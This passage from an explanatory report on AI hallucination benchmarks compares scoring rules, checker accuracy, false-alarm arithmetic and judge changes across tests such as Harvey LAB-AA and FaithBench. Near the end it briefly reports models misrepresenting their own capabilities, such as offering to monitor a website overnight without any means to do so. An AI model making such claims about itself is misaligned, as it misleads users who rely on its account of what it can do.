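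The follow-up questions may explain more of the rise. The model that wrote them had instructions to be specific, and more specific questions about a paper call for details that are harder to recall. Fan and colleagues give a similar explanation for coding, where error rates fell in later turns as requests became narrower. A coding conversation might begin with a request to build a whole program and end with one to fix a single function, which leaves less room for invented code.

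To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to correct the errors in the first answer and keep the follow-up questions the same. Zhao and colleagues did roughly the reverse. They put a false birth date at the start of a biography, and it had almost no effect on the claims that followed. A false reference might have more influence, since a follow-up question may ask about that source.

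### Do closed-book results still matter?

Many AI products can now search the web, so tests of memory may be less informative for users. Search removes most of the difficulty of short questions. Fan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 90% on SimpleQA for a version of GPT-4o with search and 95.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning and search. Since about 3% of the questions are faulty, these scores leave little room for improvement, and Fan and colleagues conclude that the benchmark is largely saturated for models that can browse.

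The FACTS results also suggest that a model can answer few questions from memory and still do well with search. GPT-5 mini answered 16% of the closed-book questions correctly and 68% of the search questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63% and 64%. The two sets of questions differ, so the gap between a model's scores doesn't measure how much search helped it, but the models' rankings on the two sets can be compared. Across the 15 models, the correlation between closed-book and search accuracy is about 0.5, or about 0.3 without Gemini 3 Pro, which came first in both. Cheng and colleagues removed search questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer from memory, which probably weakens the correlation.

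Cheng and colleagues disagree. They argue that practical tasks, such as analysing a financial report, usually need both the model's own knowledge and the information it receives, so a benchmark should test both. Without the closed-book quarter, GPT-5 mini would rise from 12th place to 6th in their ranking, and o3 would fall from 5th to outside the top ten. Gemini 3 Pro would still be first.

HalluHard partly supports both views. Search roughly halved Claude's average error rate. Switching from the small Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.5 without search helped less, lowering the rate from 79.5% to 60.0%. But search did not clearly improve Claude's code or GPT-5.2's legal answers, so what a model has learned still matters for those tasks.

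When a model decides for itself whether to search, its knowledge of its own limits also affects that decision. Fan and colleagues tested this kind of self-knowledge with 350 short questions about invented or real but obscure things. Models often declined to answer when a paper or artwork did not exist. They were more likely to guess when it was real but little known, as when asked for the dimensions of a painting by an artist from a local gallery. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure subjects leave just enough trace in the training data to make a guess worthwhile. If the same tendency governs the decision to search, a model may skip the search for the details it is most likely to get wrong. Measuring how often that happens would require a test that lets the model decide and records whether it searched.

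## How often does work that meets the request contain false statements?

Researchers have to judge both whether an output does what the user asked and whether its statements are true. Few studies do both. The image part of the FACTS suite does, and about a third of Gemini 3 Pro's sufficient answers there also contained a contradiction. A newer study does this for legal work, where an agent writes a whole document and gets no credit for it if it contains a single serious falsehood.

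### Legal documents with a hallucination check

Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, released its Legal Agent Benchmark in May 2026. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of law. Each task gives the agent a closed set of files and a short instruction, like one a partner might give a junior lawyer. In one task, a buyer wants to acquire the fictional Crestview Software Solutions for $458 million. The agent must find the contract clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, assess the risk to the deal and draft a memo for the board. A rubric of 57 pass/fail criteria covers nine legal issues hidden in the files, and the task counts as complete only if the memo passes all 57.

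A rubric like this is good at finding omissions but can miss false additions. One criterion is whether the memo notes that a licence from a company called Pinnacle stops being exclusive after a change of control. A memo could meet this criterion and the other 56, yet falsely state that another contract includes a termination right. It would still pass if no criterion covers that contract's termination terms.

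Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the benchmark on 120 private tasks. At launch in July 2026, a single model judge graded each document against the rubric alone. Claude Fable 5 came first, completing 14.2% of the tasks, according to *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026).

Version 1.1, from autumn 2026, also checks every document against the task's files. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* explains that Harvey's studies with legal professionals found that hallucinations were a primary factor in which documents lawyers preferred. A hallucination is "material" if it would mislead a reader on a substantive point, and "minor" if it is a real error but unlikely to affect the legal interpretation. The invented termination right would presumably be material, while a wrong date for a routine email would be minor.

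Only material hallucinations affect the score. Three model judges (GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5) grade each document:

task score = share of judges who pass every criterion, or 0 if there is any material hallucination

The final score is the average over the 120 tasks. If two judges pass every criterion and the third fails one, the task scores 67%, but a material hallucination would reduce that to zero. These are some results from early December 2026. "Effort" is a setting for how much work a model does before it finishes.

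| Model and effort | Criteria passed | Material hallucinations per task | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2, maximum | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full, maximum | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Qwen4 Max | 91.2% | 0.36 | 9.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3, maximum | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, medium | 90.5% | 0.03 | 8.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

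With more effort, the models wrote more complete documents but not more truthful ones. Between medium and maximum effort, GPT-6.2 Astra's final score rose from 8.1% to 15.0%, but its material hallucinations also rose, from 0.03 to 0.06 per task. Fable's material hallucinations rose from 0.56 to 0.75 per task.

### Why very different models get similar scores

Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 passed the most criteria of any model in the table and had far more material hallucinations than any other. GPT-6.2 Astra at medium effort passed the fewest criteria and had almost no material hallucinations. Their final scores differ by less than one point, or about one task out of 120, which could easily be due to chance.

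Nearly all of Astra's lost credit came from missed criteria. Its 120 documents contained only three or four material hallucinations, so the check can have cancelled the credit for at most four tasks. Muse Spark's documents contained about 200, so it must have met the full rubric more often than its score reflects and then lost the credit for many of those tasks.

The leaderboard gives only the score after the hallucination check, so the share of complete documents that contained a material hallucination has to be estimated. If Muse Spark's 200 errors were scattered at random, about 81% of its documents would contain at least one, and its score of 8.9% would mean that it met the full rubric on about 48% of tasks (8.9 ÷ 0.19). That seems too high, because no model exceeded 27.1% when another benchmarking company ran Harvey's private tasks without a hallucination check (Vals AI, *HLAB-Vals-1.1*,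 2026). So Muse Spark's errors were probably concentrated in some documents, or were rarer in its complete ones.

The check cancelled about 64% of Muse Spark's complete documents if the model met the full rubric on 25% of tasks, or about 41% if it did so on 15%. Either way, a large share of the work that fully met the request would have misled a reader on a substantive point. For Astra at medium effort, the share would be about 3% if complete documents were as likely as others to contain an error. Astra produced so few complete documents that the share could be nearly 30% if all four errors were in them.

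Vals AI's results also suggest that the check changes the ranking. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra was 12th on that board with 16.3%, behind Wonder Full with 23.3% and Qwen 4 Max with 21.3%. With the check, Astra at maximum effort is ahead of both. But Vals AI used different judges and tools and warns that its results are not comparable with those of Artificial Analysis, so the check may not explain the whole change.

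The final score is a poor measure of how often a model makes things up. Fable at maximum effort had about 25 times as many material hallucinations as Astra at medium effort and passed a similar share of criteria, yet its score was less than one point lower. The hallucination check can only take away credit a document would otherwise have received. Most documents already score zero because they miss a criterion, so false statements in them don't lower the score.

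The share of criteria passed doesn't predict complete work very well either. Harvey's public tasks have about 60 criteria each. If a model passed each criterion independently, a 96% pass rate would make 8.6% of its documents complete (0.96^60), and a 90.5% pass rate would make 0.25% complete. Astra at medium effort completed 8.1% rather than 0.25%, so its missed criteria must have been concentrated in some of the tasks.

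### Short answers in Arabic

The rate seems to be much lower in short answers. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) tested 17 models, without outside sources, on 827 questions in Arabic, such as when the schistosomiasis worm was discovered (1851). Human annotators labelled each reply. If the main answer was right but the reply added false or unsupported details, they labelled it as not hallucinated and marked the details separately as a "partial hallucination".

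Alansari and Luqman report partial hallucination rates from 0.00 to 0.04. They present these as percentages, but the figures are almost certainly proportions, because 0.04% of 827 replies would be a third of one reply. If so, between 0% and 4% of replies had a correct main answer and a false detail.

These rates appear to be shares of all replies, including those whose main answer was wrong. Dividing by the replies that were not hallucinated gives a better idea of how often an acceptable answer came with a false detail:

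| Model | Average length in words | Partial hallucinations, all replies | Replies not hallucinated | Partial hallucinations among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 14 | 4% | 34% | about 12% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 25 | 3% | 66% | about 5% |
| GPT-5 | 8 | 1% | 74% | about 1% |

The last column is approximate because the published rates are rounded. It also somewhat understates the share of correct answers that contain false statements, because replies such as "I don't know" count as not hallucinated.

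Alansari and Luqman conclude that models tend to be either fully right or fully wrong. Much of this is probably because they told the models to answer briefly and without additional details, and a reply of eight words has little room for a false detail. They also note that, among the models with relatively few wrong answers, those that wrote longer replies tended to have more partial hallucinations, most often wrong numbers or names.

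The questions were also unusually hard. Alansari and Luqman kept only the questions from their first pool on which at least three models hallucinated, then wrote 500 new ones based on the patterns that had caused errors. This raises the number of wrong main answers, but its effect on the accuracy of details around right answers is less clear. These rates are more likely to be too low than too high for longer replies to ordinary questions.

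### Legal research tools in 2024

A correct answer can also cite a source that doesn't support it. Magesh, Surani and colleagues looked for this in three legal research products that retrieve documents before they answer (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2025). They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before testing. They ran the questions on Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and OpenAI's GPT-4 in March and April 2024, and on Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in late May. GPT-4 answered without any documents.

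Legal experts first judged whether each reply was correct. For correct replies, they then judged whether the cited sources supported the key statements. Magesh and colleagues illustrate the categories with a question about whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

| Reply | Category |
|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right | Accurate |
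| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Hallucinated |
| Yes, with no source | Incomplete |
| A refusal to answer | Incomplete |
| No such right exists | Hallucinated |

Lexis+ AI gave accurate replies to 65% of the questions, Westlaw to about 42% and Ask Practical Law AI to about 19%. Westlaw hallucinated on a third of the questions, and the other two products on slightly more than a sixth each. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete replies 62% of the time, partly because it searches only articles by its own lawyers. Among complete replies, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's and 44% of Westlaw's were hallucinated.

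These rates do not show how often a right answer contained a false detail. Any false statement made a reply "incorrect", so a reply that answered the question correctly but got one date wrong was counted with replies that got the law backwards. The hallucination rate also includes correct replies with citations that didn't support the answer, so it gives only an upper limit. At most a third of Westlaw's replies answered the question correctly but also included a false statement or such a citation.

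Some of the errors misstated real cases. A Lexis+ AI answer described a Missouri law against unauthorised camping on state land, citing a case in which the state's Supreme Court had struck the law down. A Westlaw answer stated that the US Supreme Court had established a rule about loan collateral in *Robers v. United States*, when the court had held the opposite.

Westlaw's replies were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. Magesh and colleagues give this as one reason for Westlaw's higher hallucination rate. But length alone can't explain the differences, because Lexis+ AI gave longer replies than Ask Practical Law AI and hallucinated at about the same rate.

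A fourth expert, who worked only from the written instructions, relabelled 48 replies and agreed with the original label on 85% of them, so the labels are fairly reliable. But the products have changed since 2024, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) therefore advises reading the study with caution. It also notes that in April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. This shows that errors still reach courts, but a single case is not enough to estimate how often.

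### Should one material error cancel the rest?

Grupen and colleagues defend all-or-nothing grading by arguing that a report which finds eight of a deal's ten risks is not 80% useful, because either missing risk could change the economics of the deal or surface after it closes. Their argument is about omissions, but it applies at least as well to false statements, because a reader who knows that a report contains one false statement, but not which one, has to check every statement.

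One error can also do serious damage outside a benchmark, even when the rest of the work is accurate. Fortune (2026) reports that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised after rival lawyers found a hallucination in one of its bankruptcy filings.

Harvey's *BigLaw Bench* (2024) reports that about 0.2% of the sentences the company's own assistant wrote contained a hallucinated claim. At that rate, about a third of 200-sentence documents would contain at least one, if errors were independent.

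Several other tests give no credit to work with a serious fault. Artificial Analysis explains that AutomationBench-AA, which tests agents on office software, gives a model zero for a task if the model breaks any rule about what it must leave alone. FrontierCode 2.0 gives zero to a code change that fails any "blocking" check. In MLCR-AA, a test on medical records, an answer must be complete and must not contradict the record.

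The main drawback of all-or-nothing scoring is that it loses information. A document with one material hallucination scores zero, the same as a document with ten or a document with none that misses one criterion. It is also hard to tell models apart when few documents pass. In the first version of Harvey LAB-AA, 13 of the 28 models scored zero.

All-or-nothing scores are also very sensitive to mistakes by the checker. Suppose a checker wrongly flags one true statement in every 1,000 as a material hallucination. A document with 200 true statements would then have an 18% chance of losing all credit. The scores are just as sensitive to the line between material and minor errors, because reclassifying a single error can change a task's score from 100% to zero.

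Graded penalties avoid these jumps. *DUET* (2026) trains agents to do and grade spreadsheet work. Its grading instructions give 7 or 8 points out of 10 to work that meets the core request but contains a small fault, such as an inaccurate claim. *MA-Bench* (2026) tests written plans and includes rubric items for specific mistakes. Its scores can fall below zero, because stopping at zero would hide some of those mistakes. But its judge receives only the plan and the rubric, not the source material, so it can catch only the mistakes listed in the rubric.

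*SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of software design, subtracts points when a proposal contradicts the design that experts accepted. Proposals that match nothing in the rubric neither gain nor lose points, since they may be good ideas the experts didn't consider. This is fair for design work, but the same rule would not subtract points for an invented termination right in a legal memo.

The choice of scoring rule can change which model looks best. This table applies several rules to the published Harvey LAB-AA averages. The fourth row follows AutomationBench-AA in giving partial credit for criteria but zero to any document with a material hallucination. It is calculated as if the errors were scattered at random.

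| Scoring rule | Muse Spark 1.3 | GPT-6.2 Astra, medium | Claude Fable 5.2, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria passed, no penalty | 96.0 | 90.5 | 91.0 |
| Minus 2 points per material hallucination | 92.6 | 90.4 | 89.5 |
| Minus 10 points per material hallucination | 79.2 | 90.2 | 83.5 |
| Criteria passed, zero for any material hallucination | about 18 | about 88 | about 43 |
| Harvey LAB-AA's own rule | 8.9 | 8.1 | 7.2 |

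Astra scores higher than Muse Spark once the penalty for each material hallucination exceeds about 3.3 points, the value of two criteria in a rubric of 60. Most lawyers would probably consider a statement that misleads the reader on a substantive point worse than two missing items. The choice also depends on who reads the document next. A partner who will check every statement against the files may prefer Muse Spark's more complete draft and correct one or two errors, but a client who will act on the document without checking it would be much safer with Astra's.

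The fourth rule separates the three models most clearly because it also counts material hallucinations in incomplete documents. Its figures for Muse Spark and Fable would be higher if their errors came in groups, as Muse Spark's probably do. Even so, it seems better than the current rule for judging whether a model's work can be trusted. The current rule is closer to a measure of whether the work is finished.

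## How reliable are the automatic checkers?

Most scores for long answers come from an automatic checker that makes mistakes. It can go wrong when it splits the text into claims, looks for evidence, or judges whether each claim is true.

### From the split to the verdict

Splitting a reply into separate claims can change its meaning. Suppose a reply correctly says that the Eiffel Tower was the world's tallest structure until the Chrysler Building overtook it. If the checker shortens this to "The Eiffel Tower is the world's tallest structure", it will penalise the model for a claim the model did not make. *The Warrant Gap* (2026), a paper on automatic fact-checking, describes a conflict between isolating each claim and keeping the context that gives it meaning. To find evidence, its method breaks a claim into who, what, when, where, why and how. It then compares that evidence with the full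 claim.

*TriQua* (2026) tests directly whether extracted claims have lost their context. A model judge reads each claim alone and searches for words that point to something outside it, such as "she" or "the study". The judge accepts references that any reader would understand, such as "the Moon".

Splitting too little causes a different error. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that when a checker treated a statement with several parts as one claim, it sometimes accepted the whole statement on evidence for only part of it. For example, a checker could accept "The tower opened in 1889 after five years of construction" after finding a page that gave only the opening year.

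In the same analysis, the checker sometimes accepted ambiguous or outdated evidence. A web page from before March 2022, for example, would support the tower's old height of 324 metres. Missing evidence can lead checkers to reject true claims, because many of them count a claim without support as an error. This probably happened often in Jafari and colleagues' test of biographies.

Small failure rates add up over these steps. If the split, the evidence and the verdict are each sound for 95% of claims, and failures at each step are independent, all three are sound for only about 86% of claims.

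### SAFE and the crowd workers

The best-known comparison between an automatic checker and people tested SAFE, which checks claims with Google searches. *Long-form factuality in large language models* compared SAFE's verdicts with those of crowd workers on about 16,000 facts, and the two agreed on 72%. The researchers then examined a random sample of 100 disagreements and found that SAFE was right in 76.

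Google DeepMind's researchers concluded that language models can rate facts at a "superhuman" level. In VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus objects that the word might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker". VentureBeat agrees that supporting the claim would require comparing the models with expert fact-checkers.

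The published figures allow a rough estimate of each side's accuracy. SAFE was wrong in 24% of the disagreements, which made up 28% of the facts, so its accuracy was at most about 93%. That of the crowd workers was at most about 79%. The sample covered only disagreements, so it left out any facts that both sides got wrong, which would lower both figures.

A 7% error rate is good for a checker, but it is about as large as the share of unsupported claims that Zhao and colleagues found in biographies written by GPT-4o. With such a checker, it would be hard to tell how many of the reported errors were the model's rather than the checker's.

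### How well detectors match expert labels

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) used a stricter standard. Its 660 summaries, written by ten models from the same 66 passages, came from the leaderboard of Vectara, where many of the researchers worked. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked every part of a summary that the source didn't support. They labelled it "benign" if it was true or reasonable and a reader would accept it, "questionable" if people might disagree about it, and otherwise "unwanted". For example, if an article about the Eiffel Tower didn't mention wrought iron, a summary that did would contain only a benign hallucination.

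Bao and colleagues measured detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hallucinated summaries a detector flags and the share of sound summaries it passes. Guessing gives 50%. The best detector, GPT-4 Turbo acting as a judge, reached 57.7%. Vectara's own HHEM-2.1 reached 55.7%, and its free version reached 51.4%.

These results understate how well the detectors work in ordinary use, because the researchers chose summaries on which five popular detectors disagreed. When detectors split evenly on a summary, half of them must be wrong, so the selection partly explains an average near 50%. But GPT-4 Turbo was not one of the five and still did only slightly better than guessing, so the summaries must also have been hard for detectors in general.

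Human annotators also found these judgments hard. Before they discussed their disagreements, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was sometimes zero. Afterwards it was 0.75 for the clear cases and 0.58 when "questionable" counted as a separate category.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors on four sets of summaries with human labels, including FaithBench. GPT-4o had the highest average balanced accuracy, at 77.4%. The free version of HHEM, which Vectara's leaderboard used at the time, averaged 65.8% when it judged whole summaries. It has only 110 million parameters but did better than several larger models.

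Tamber and colleagues then introduced FaithJudge, which gives the judging model other summaries of the same article, along with the errors that people marked in them. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose to 84%, compared with 68.8% for the best method without such examples. But people must first label several summaries of every article, so FaithJudge works only on a fixed set of articles.

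A detector that misjudges individual summaries could still rank models correctly if its mistakes affected all models equally. Tamber and colleagues compared ten models, which make 45 pairs, and report that FaithJudge ordered six pairs differently from the human labels, while the existing leaderboard ordered 16 differently. But the rankings in the 2024 paper imply that the leaderboard differed on only about six pairs, so the result seems to depend on which version of the labels and the leaderboard the researchers used.

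### Tests that flatter the detector

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* that many tests of detectors are too easy. Some use hallucinations that a model wrote on request, which differ from the ones that models produce by accident. The researchers trained the same kind of detector separately for each of three tests. It scored 0.996 on the test with requested hallucinations, but at most 0.67 on the two with accidental ones.

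These figures are F1 scores, which combine the share of a detector's flags that are right with the share of hallucinated responses it catches. Chen and colleagues built the test, TRIVIA+, from responses to questions with supplied documents, some as long as 94,000 characters. About 35% of the responses contain a hallucination. Up to six people labelled each sentence, because a single annotator was right only about 77% of the time, even after training. That is close to the 79% upper limit for SAFE's crowd workers, though the tasks were different.

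The best detector on TRIVIA+, a plain model judge with a carefully written prompt, scored 0.69. It caught 82% of the hallucinated responses, and 60% of its flags were right. On documents of more than 5,000 characters, its score fell to 0.62 and the trained detector's fell to 0.50. The judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024. Current models would probably do better, but many published hallucination rates come from judges of that generation.

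A checker with high recall can still be unreliable if it flags many responses that contain no hallucinations. The detector SelfCheckGPT has a model answer the same question several times and looks for inconsistencies between the answers. On RAGTruth, an older test with human labels, it caught 94% of the hallucinated responses, but only 21% of the responses it flagged contained a hallucination. Its accuracy of 36% implies that it flagged about four in five responses, although fewer than one in five contained a hallucination.

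The labels can also make a detector look better than it is. Human labels are expensive, so researchers often have a model produce them. Chen and colleagues tried this with TRIVIA+, and the model's labels matched the human ones only 75% of the time. They then scored the detectors against both sets:

| Detector | F1 with human labels | F1 with a model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge with a few examples | 0.69 | 0.93 |
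| Model judge with an optimised prompt | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Trained detector | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The first two detectors use variants of the prompt that produced the model's labels, so they tend to repeat the model's mistakes, which then count as correct. A benchmark's judge could score above 90% accuracy against another model's verdicts but agree with people far less often.

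Faulty labels in the training data did less damage, lowering the trained detector's score from 0.66 to between 0.63 and 0.64. The drop is small enough that chance could explain part of it.

### True claims in a misleading order

A checker can also judge every claim correctly and still miss that the whole text is misleading. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. A second version describes the same events but puts the outing with John first, so it seems to have provoked the violence. Every event in the second version happened, but the reader will blame the wrong person because of the changed order.

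Their benchmark, MontageLie, has 1,303 cases based on television transcripts and books. For each one, GPT-4o mini divided an accurate summary into events. The researchers' software shuffled the events, and GPT-4o mini rewrote them as a continuous story in the new order. The cases have four levels of difficulty. In the easiest, 80% to 90% of all pairs of events are in the wrong order, and in the hardest, only 5% to 15% are. People who read 200 of the altered summaries found that nearly all kept the events intact but changed the meaning.

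The score is the chance that a checker rates an accurate summary above a misleading one, so 50% is no better than a coin toss. FActScore, AlignScore and DoveScore check smaller units, while GPT-4o mini in the third row reads the whole text:

| Checker | What it checks | Easiest level | Hardest level | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Each fact separately | 50.9% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
| AlignScore | Each sentence separately | 56.5% | 56.3% | 56.6% |
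| GPT-4o mini | The whole summary | 68.8% | 58.6% | 64.2% |
| DoveScore | Each fact, and the order of events | 69.1% | 57.9% | 65.3% |

FActScore gives this result because it checks whether each event happened, and every event in these summaries did. A better model judge wouldn't help, because the order of events is lost before the judge receives the claims.

DoveScore is the researchers' own attempt at a remedy. It separates events from descriptions, such as "octopuses have three hearts", whose order doesn't matter. If *α* is the share of claims that are events:

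DoveScore = α × share of events supported × order score + (1 − α) × share of descriptions supported

The order score is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order, counting only supported events. For example, a summary might contain six events and four descriptions, all true, but reverse five of the 15 event pairs. Its claim precision would be 100%, its order score would be 10 ÷ 15, or 0.67, and its DoveScore would be 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4, or 0.80.

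In practice this did only one point better than having the same model read the whole summary. Reading the whole text also worked better with larger models. Scores in the Qwen 3 family rose from 51% with 1.7 billion parameters to 63% with 32 billion, so a current model would probably do better on many of these summaries. MontageLie doesn't measure how often ordinary AI replies mislead in this way, because Zheng and colleagues created every misleading summary on purpose.

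### Few false claims, many false alarms

Even a fairly accurate checker can greatly exaggerate the number of errors when errors are rare. Suppose that 1% of a model's claims are false. A checker catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 4% of the true ones. Out of 10,000 claims:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| True claims | 396 | 9,504 | 9,900 |
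| Total | 476 | 9,524 | 10,000 |

The checker reports that 4.8% of the claims are false, almost five times the real figure, and only about one flag in six is right (80 ÷ 476). If *p* is the real share of false claims, *t* the share of them that the checker catches, and *f* the share of true claims that it wrongly flags, then:

reported share = t × p + f × (1 − p)

With the same checker, the size of the distortion depends on the model:

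| Really false | Reported as false | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.4% | 9% |
| 1% | 4.8% | 17% |
| 5% | 7.8% | 51% |
| 20% | 19.2% | 83% |

The score therefore becomes less informative as models improve. One model in the table makes half as many false claims as another, but their reported rates differ by less than half a percentage point. False alarms distort response error rates even more. If false alarms were independent, a reply with thirty true claims would have a 71% chance of at least one.

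FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 FaithBench summaries with unwanted hallucinations and 27 of the 203 sound ones, so 92% of its flags were right. That share is high partly because two-thirds of these summaries had unwanted hallucinations. If a model hallucinated in only 5% of its summaries and FaithJudge made mistakes at the same rates, it would report a hallucination rate of about 17%, and only a quarter of its flags would be right. Its false alarms would probably be rarer on ordinary summaries, which are easier to judge than FaithBench's.

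In principle, a benchmark can correct for this by solving the formula for *p*:

p = (reported share − f) ÷ (t − f)

With the figures above, that gives 0.76 ÷ 76, or 1%. But the answer depends heavily on *f*. If the checker wrongly flagged 3% of true claims instead of 4%, the same calculation would give a real error rate of 2.3%. People would have to check about 5,900 true claims to measure a false alarm rate of 4% to within half a percentage point, and Zhao and colleagues' annotators checked 786 claims in all.

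A checker raises far fewer false alarms if it counts a claim as an error only when the sources contradict it, and not when they merely fail to support it. Luo and colleagues' audit of investment memos used this stricter definition to check claims against company filings, and human reviewers upheld 94% of the refutations they sampled. If that share held for Codex, whose claims the filings rarely refuted, the checker wrongly refuted only about one in 1,000 of Codex's claims. However, this definition misses false claims that the filings don't mention.

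### When the judge changes

Replacing the judge can also change scores even when the models being tested stay the same. On 6 August 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge for AA-Omniscience, and also began using Luna to grade two other tests. The company chose Luna because its grades agreed strongly with human judgment.

Most models' scores changed by less than one point on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, and the same models stayed at the top. Muse Spark 1.2 changed the most, gaining 2.7 points. The same update also changed the tasks and grading of a banking test, so the new judges may not account for all of these differences.

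The announcement gives no separate figures for AA-Omniscience, where the changes could be larger than in a combined index. If a new judge accepts an answer that the old judge marked incorrect on one question in every hundred, the net score rises by two points, because the model gains a correct answer and loses an incorrect one. First and third place on the December leaderboard were three points apart.

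The choice of judge can change which model ranks first. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge the same responses. Llama 4 Maverick and o3-mini each found the fewest hallucinations in Gemini 2.0 Flash's responses. Gemini ranked o3-mini first, flagging 29 of o3-mini's responses and 31 of its own. Researchers often use several judges because they worry that a model will favour its own responses, but Gemini didn't do so here.

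### Checks by people who know the answer

People who know a subject well can catch errors that an automatic checker would miss, but they can cover far less material. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), for example, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and assessed the responses by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

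Full Fact scores chatbots on factuality, openness about their sources and uncertainty, whether their information is current, whether they give the same answer over time, and whether they treat democratically important questions in a balanced way. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

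An automatic checker could easily pass that last kind of answer. A page about the rules in England might seem to support the claim that voters need photo ID, and a judge would need to know that the rules can differ elsewhere. Asking the same questions every day can also show, as a single test can't, that a chatbot may answer correctly on one day and wrongly on another. With only 22 questions, though, the results are better for identifying kinds of error than for estimating how common they are.

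In *MonperrusBench* (2026), the software researcher Martin Monperrus avoided the problem of finding evidence by asking 33 models for a biography of himself and counting the false statements. Thirteen models made none, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.1 made two, Gemini 3 Pro four, Grok 4 nine, and the small open model gpt-oss-20b at least ten. The false statements included the wrong doctoral supervisor, invented awards, and credit for a program that only his former students had written. A checker that searched the web might well accept the last claim, because his name would probably appear near theirs.

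A model that made no errors didn't necessarily know a lot about Monperrus. He did not count the true claims, and the shortest biography, which was one-eighth as long as the longest, came from one of the thirteen models with no errors. Each model also wrote only one biography. Counting errors takes some judgment even when the person counting knows the facts for certain. For example, the paper reports eight incorrect facts for GPT-4 in one place and seven in another.

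Monperrus also tested whether models could do the checking. He gave five judges each biography and a list of all the false statements he had found, and asked which of those statements appeared in the text. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with an F1 of 0.93, even though its own biography of him contained four errors. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.81, GPT-5.2 0.74 and GPT-4o mini only 0.29. This task is much easier than fact-checking, because matching a text against a list requires no knowledge of the facts. Even so, about a third of GPT-5.2's matches were wrong. No judge can use this method to find a false statement that isn't already on the list.

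## Why does one model receive such different hallucination rates?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That autumn, published results for the model included hallucination rates of 51% and 4.2%, and a count of 0.03 hallucinations per task. These figures are compatible because the tests used different tasks and counted different errors.

| | AA-Omniscience | OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark | Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 |
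|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A hard question about one fact | Not stated | An instruction to write a legal document |
| Tools | None | Not stated | A closed set of files and tools to work with them |
| Evidence | An answer key | Not stated | The task's files |
| Unit counted | Wrong answers | Not stated | Material hallucinations |
| Denominator | Questions the model didn't get right | Not stated | Tasks |
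| GPT-6 Astra | 51% | 4.2% | 0.03 per task |

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported the 51% rate for Astra at maximum effort on 9 September, a month before changing the question set. Because the rate covers only missed questions, Astra gave about 20 wrong answers per 100 questions if it got 60% right, and about 26 if it got 50% right. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a rate of 92%, and its accuracy was four percentage points lower. The announcement's claim that Astra "hallucinates half as much" is therefore fair for both the rate and the number of wrong answers.

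The 0.03 is the average number of material hallucinations per task. Over the 120 tasks on Artificial Analysis' legal leaderboard, that is three or four in total, so at most about 3% of Astra's documents contained one. Astra was given the facts, and the count excludes minor errors. The same documents met 90.6% of the criteria, but the final score was only 8.6% because few of them were complete.

It is less clear what the 4.2% measures, but it is probably the rate of false claims about what the model can do. If so, it does not cover wrong dates or names. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the figure under "Alignment", beside tests of whether the model stays within its permissions. The only hallucination test it describes in words concerns misleading claims about the model's own capabilities. An example would be offering to monitor a website overnight without any means of doing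 so. OpenAI says Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent itself in this way. That is close to the ratio on the internal benchmark, where Sol's rate of 12.2% was 2.9 times Astra's.

### Changing one condition at a time

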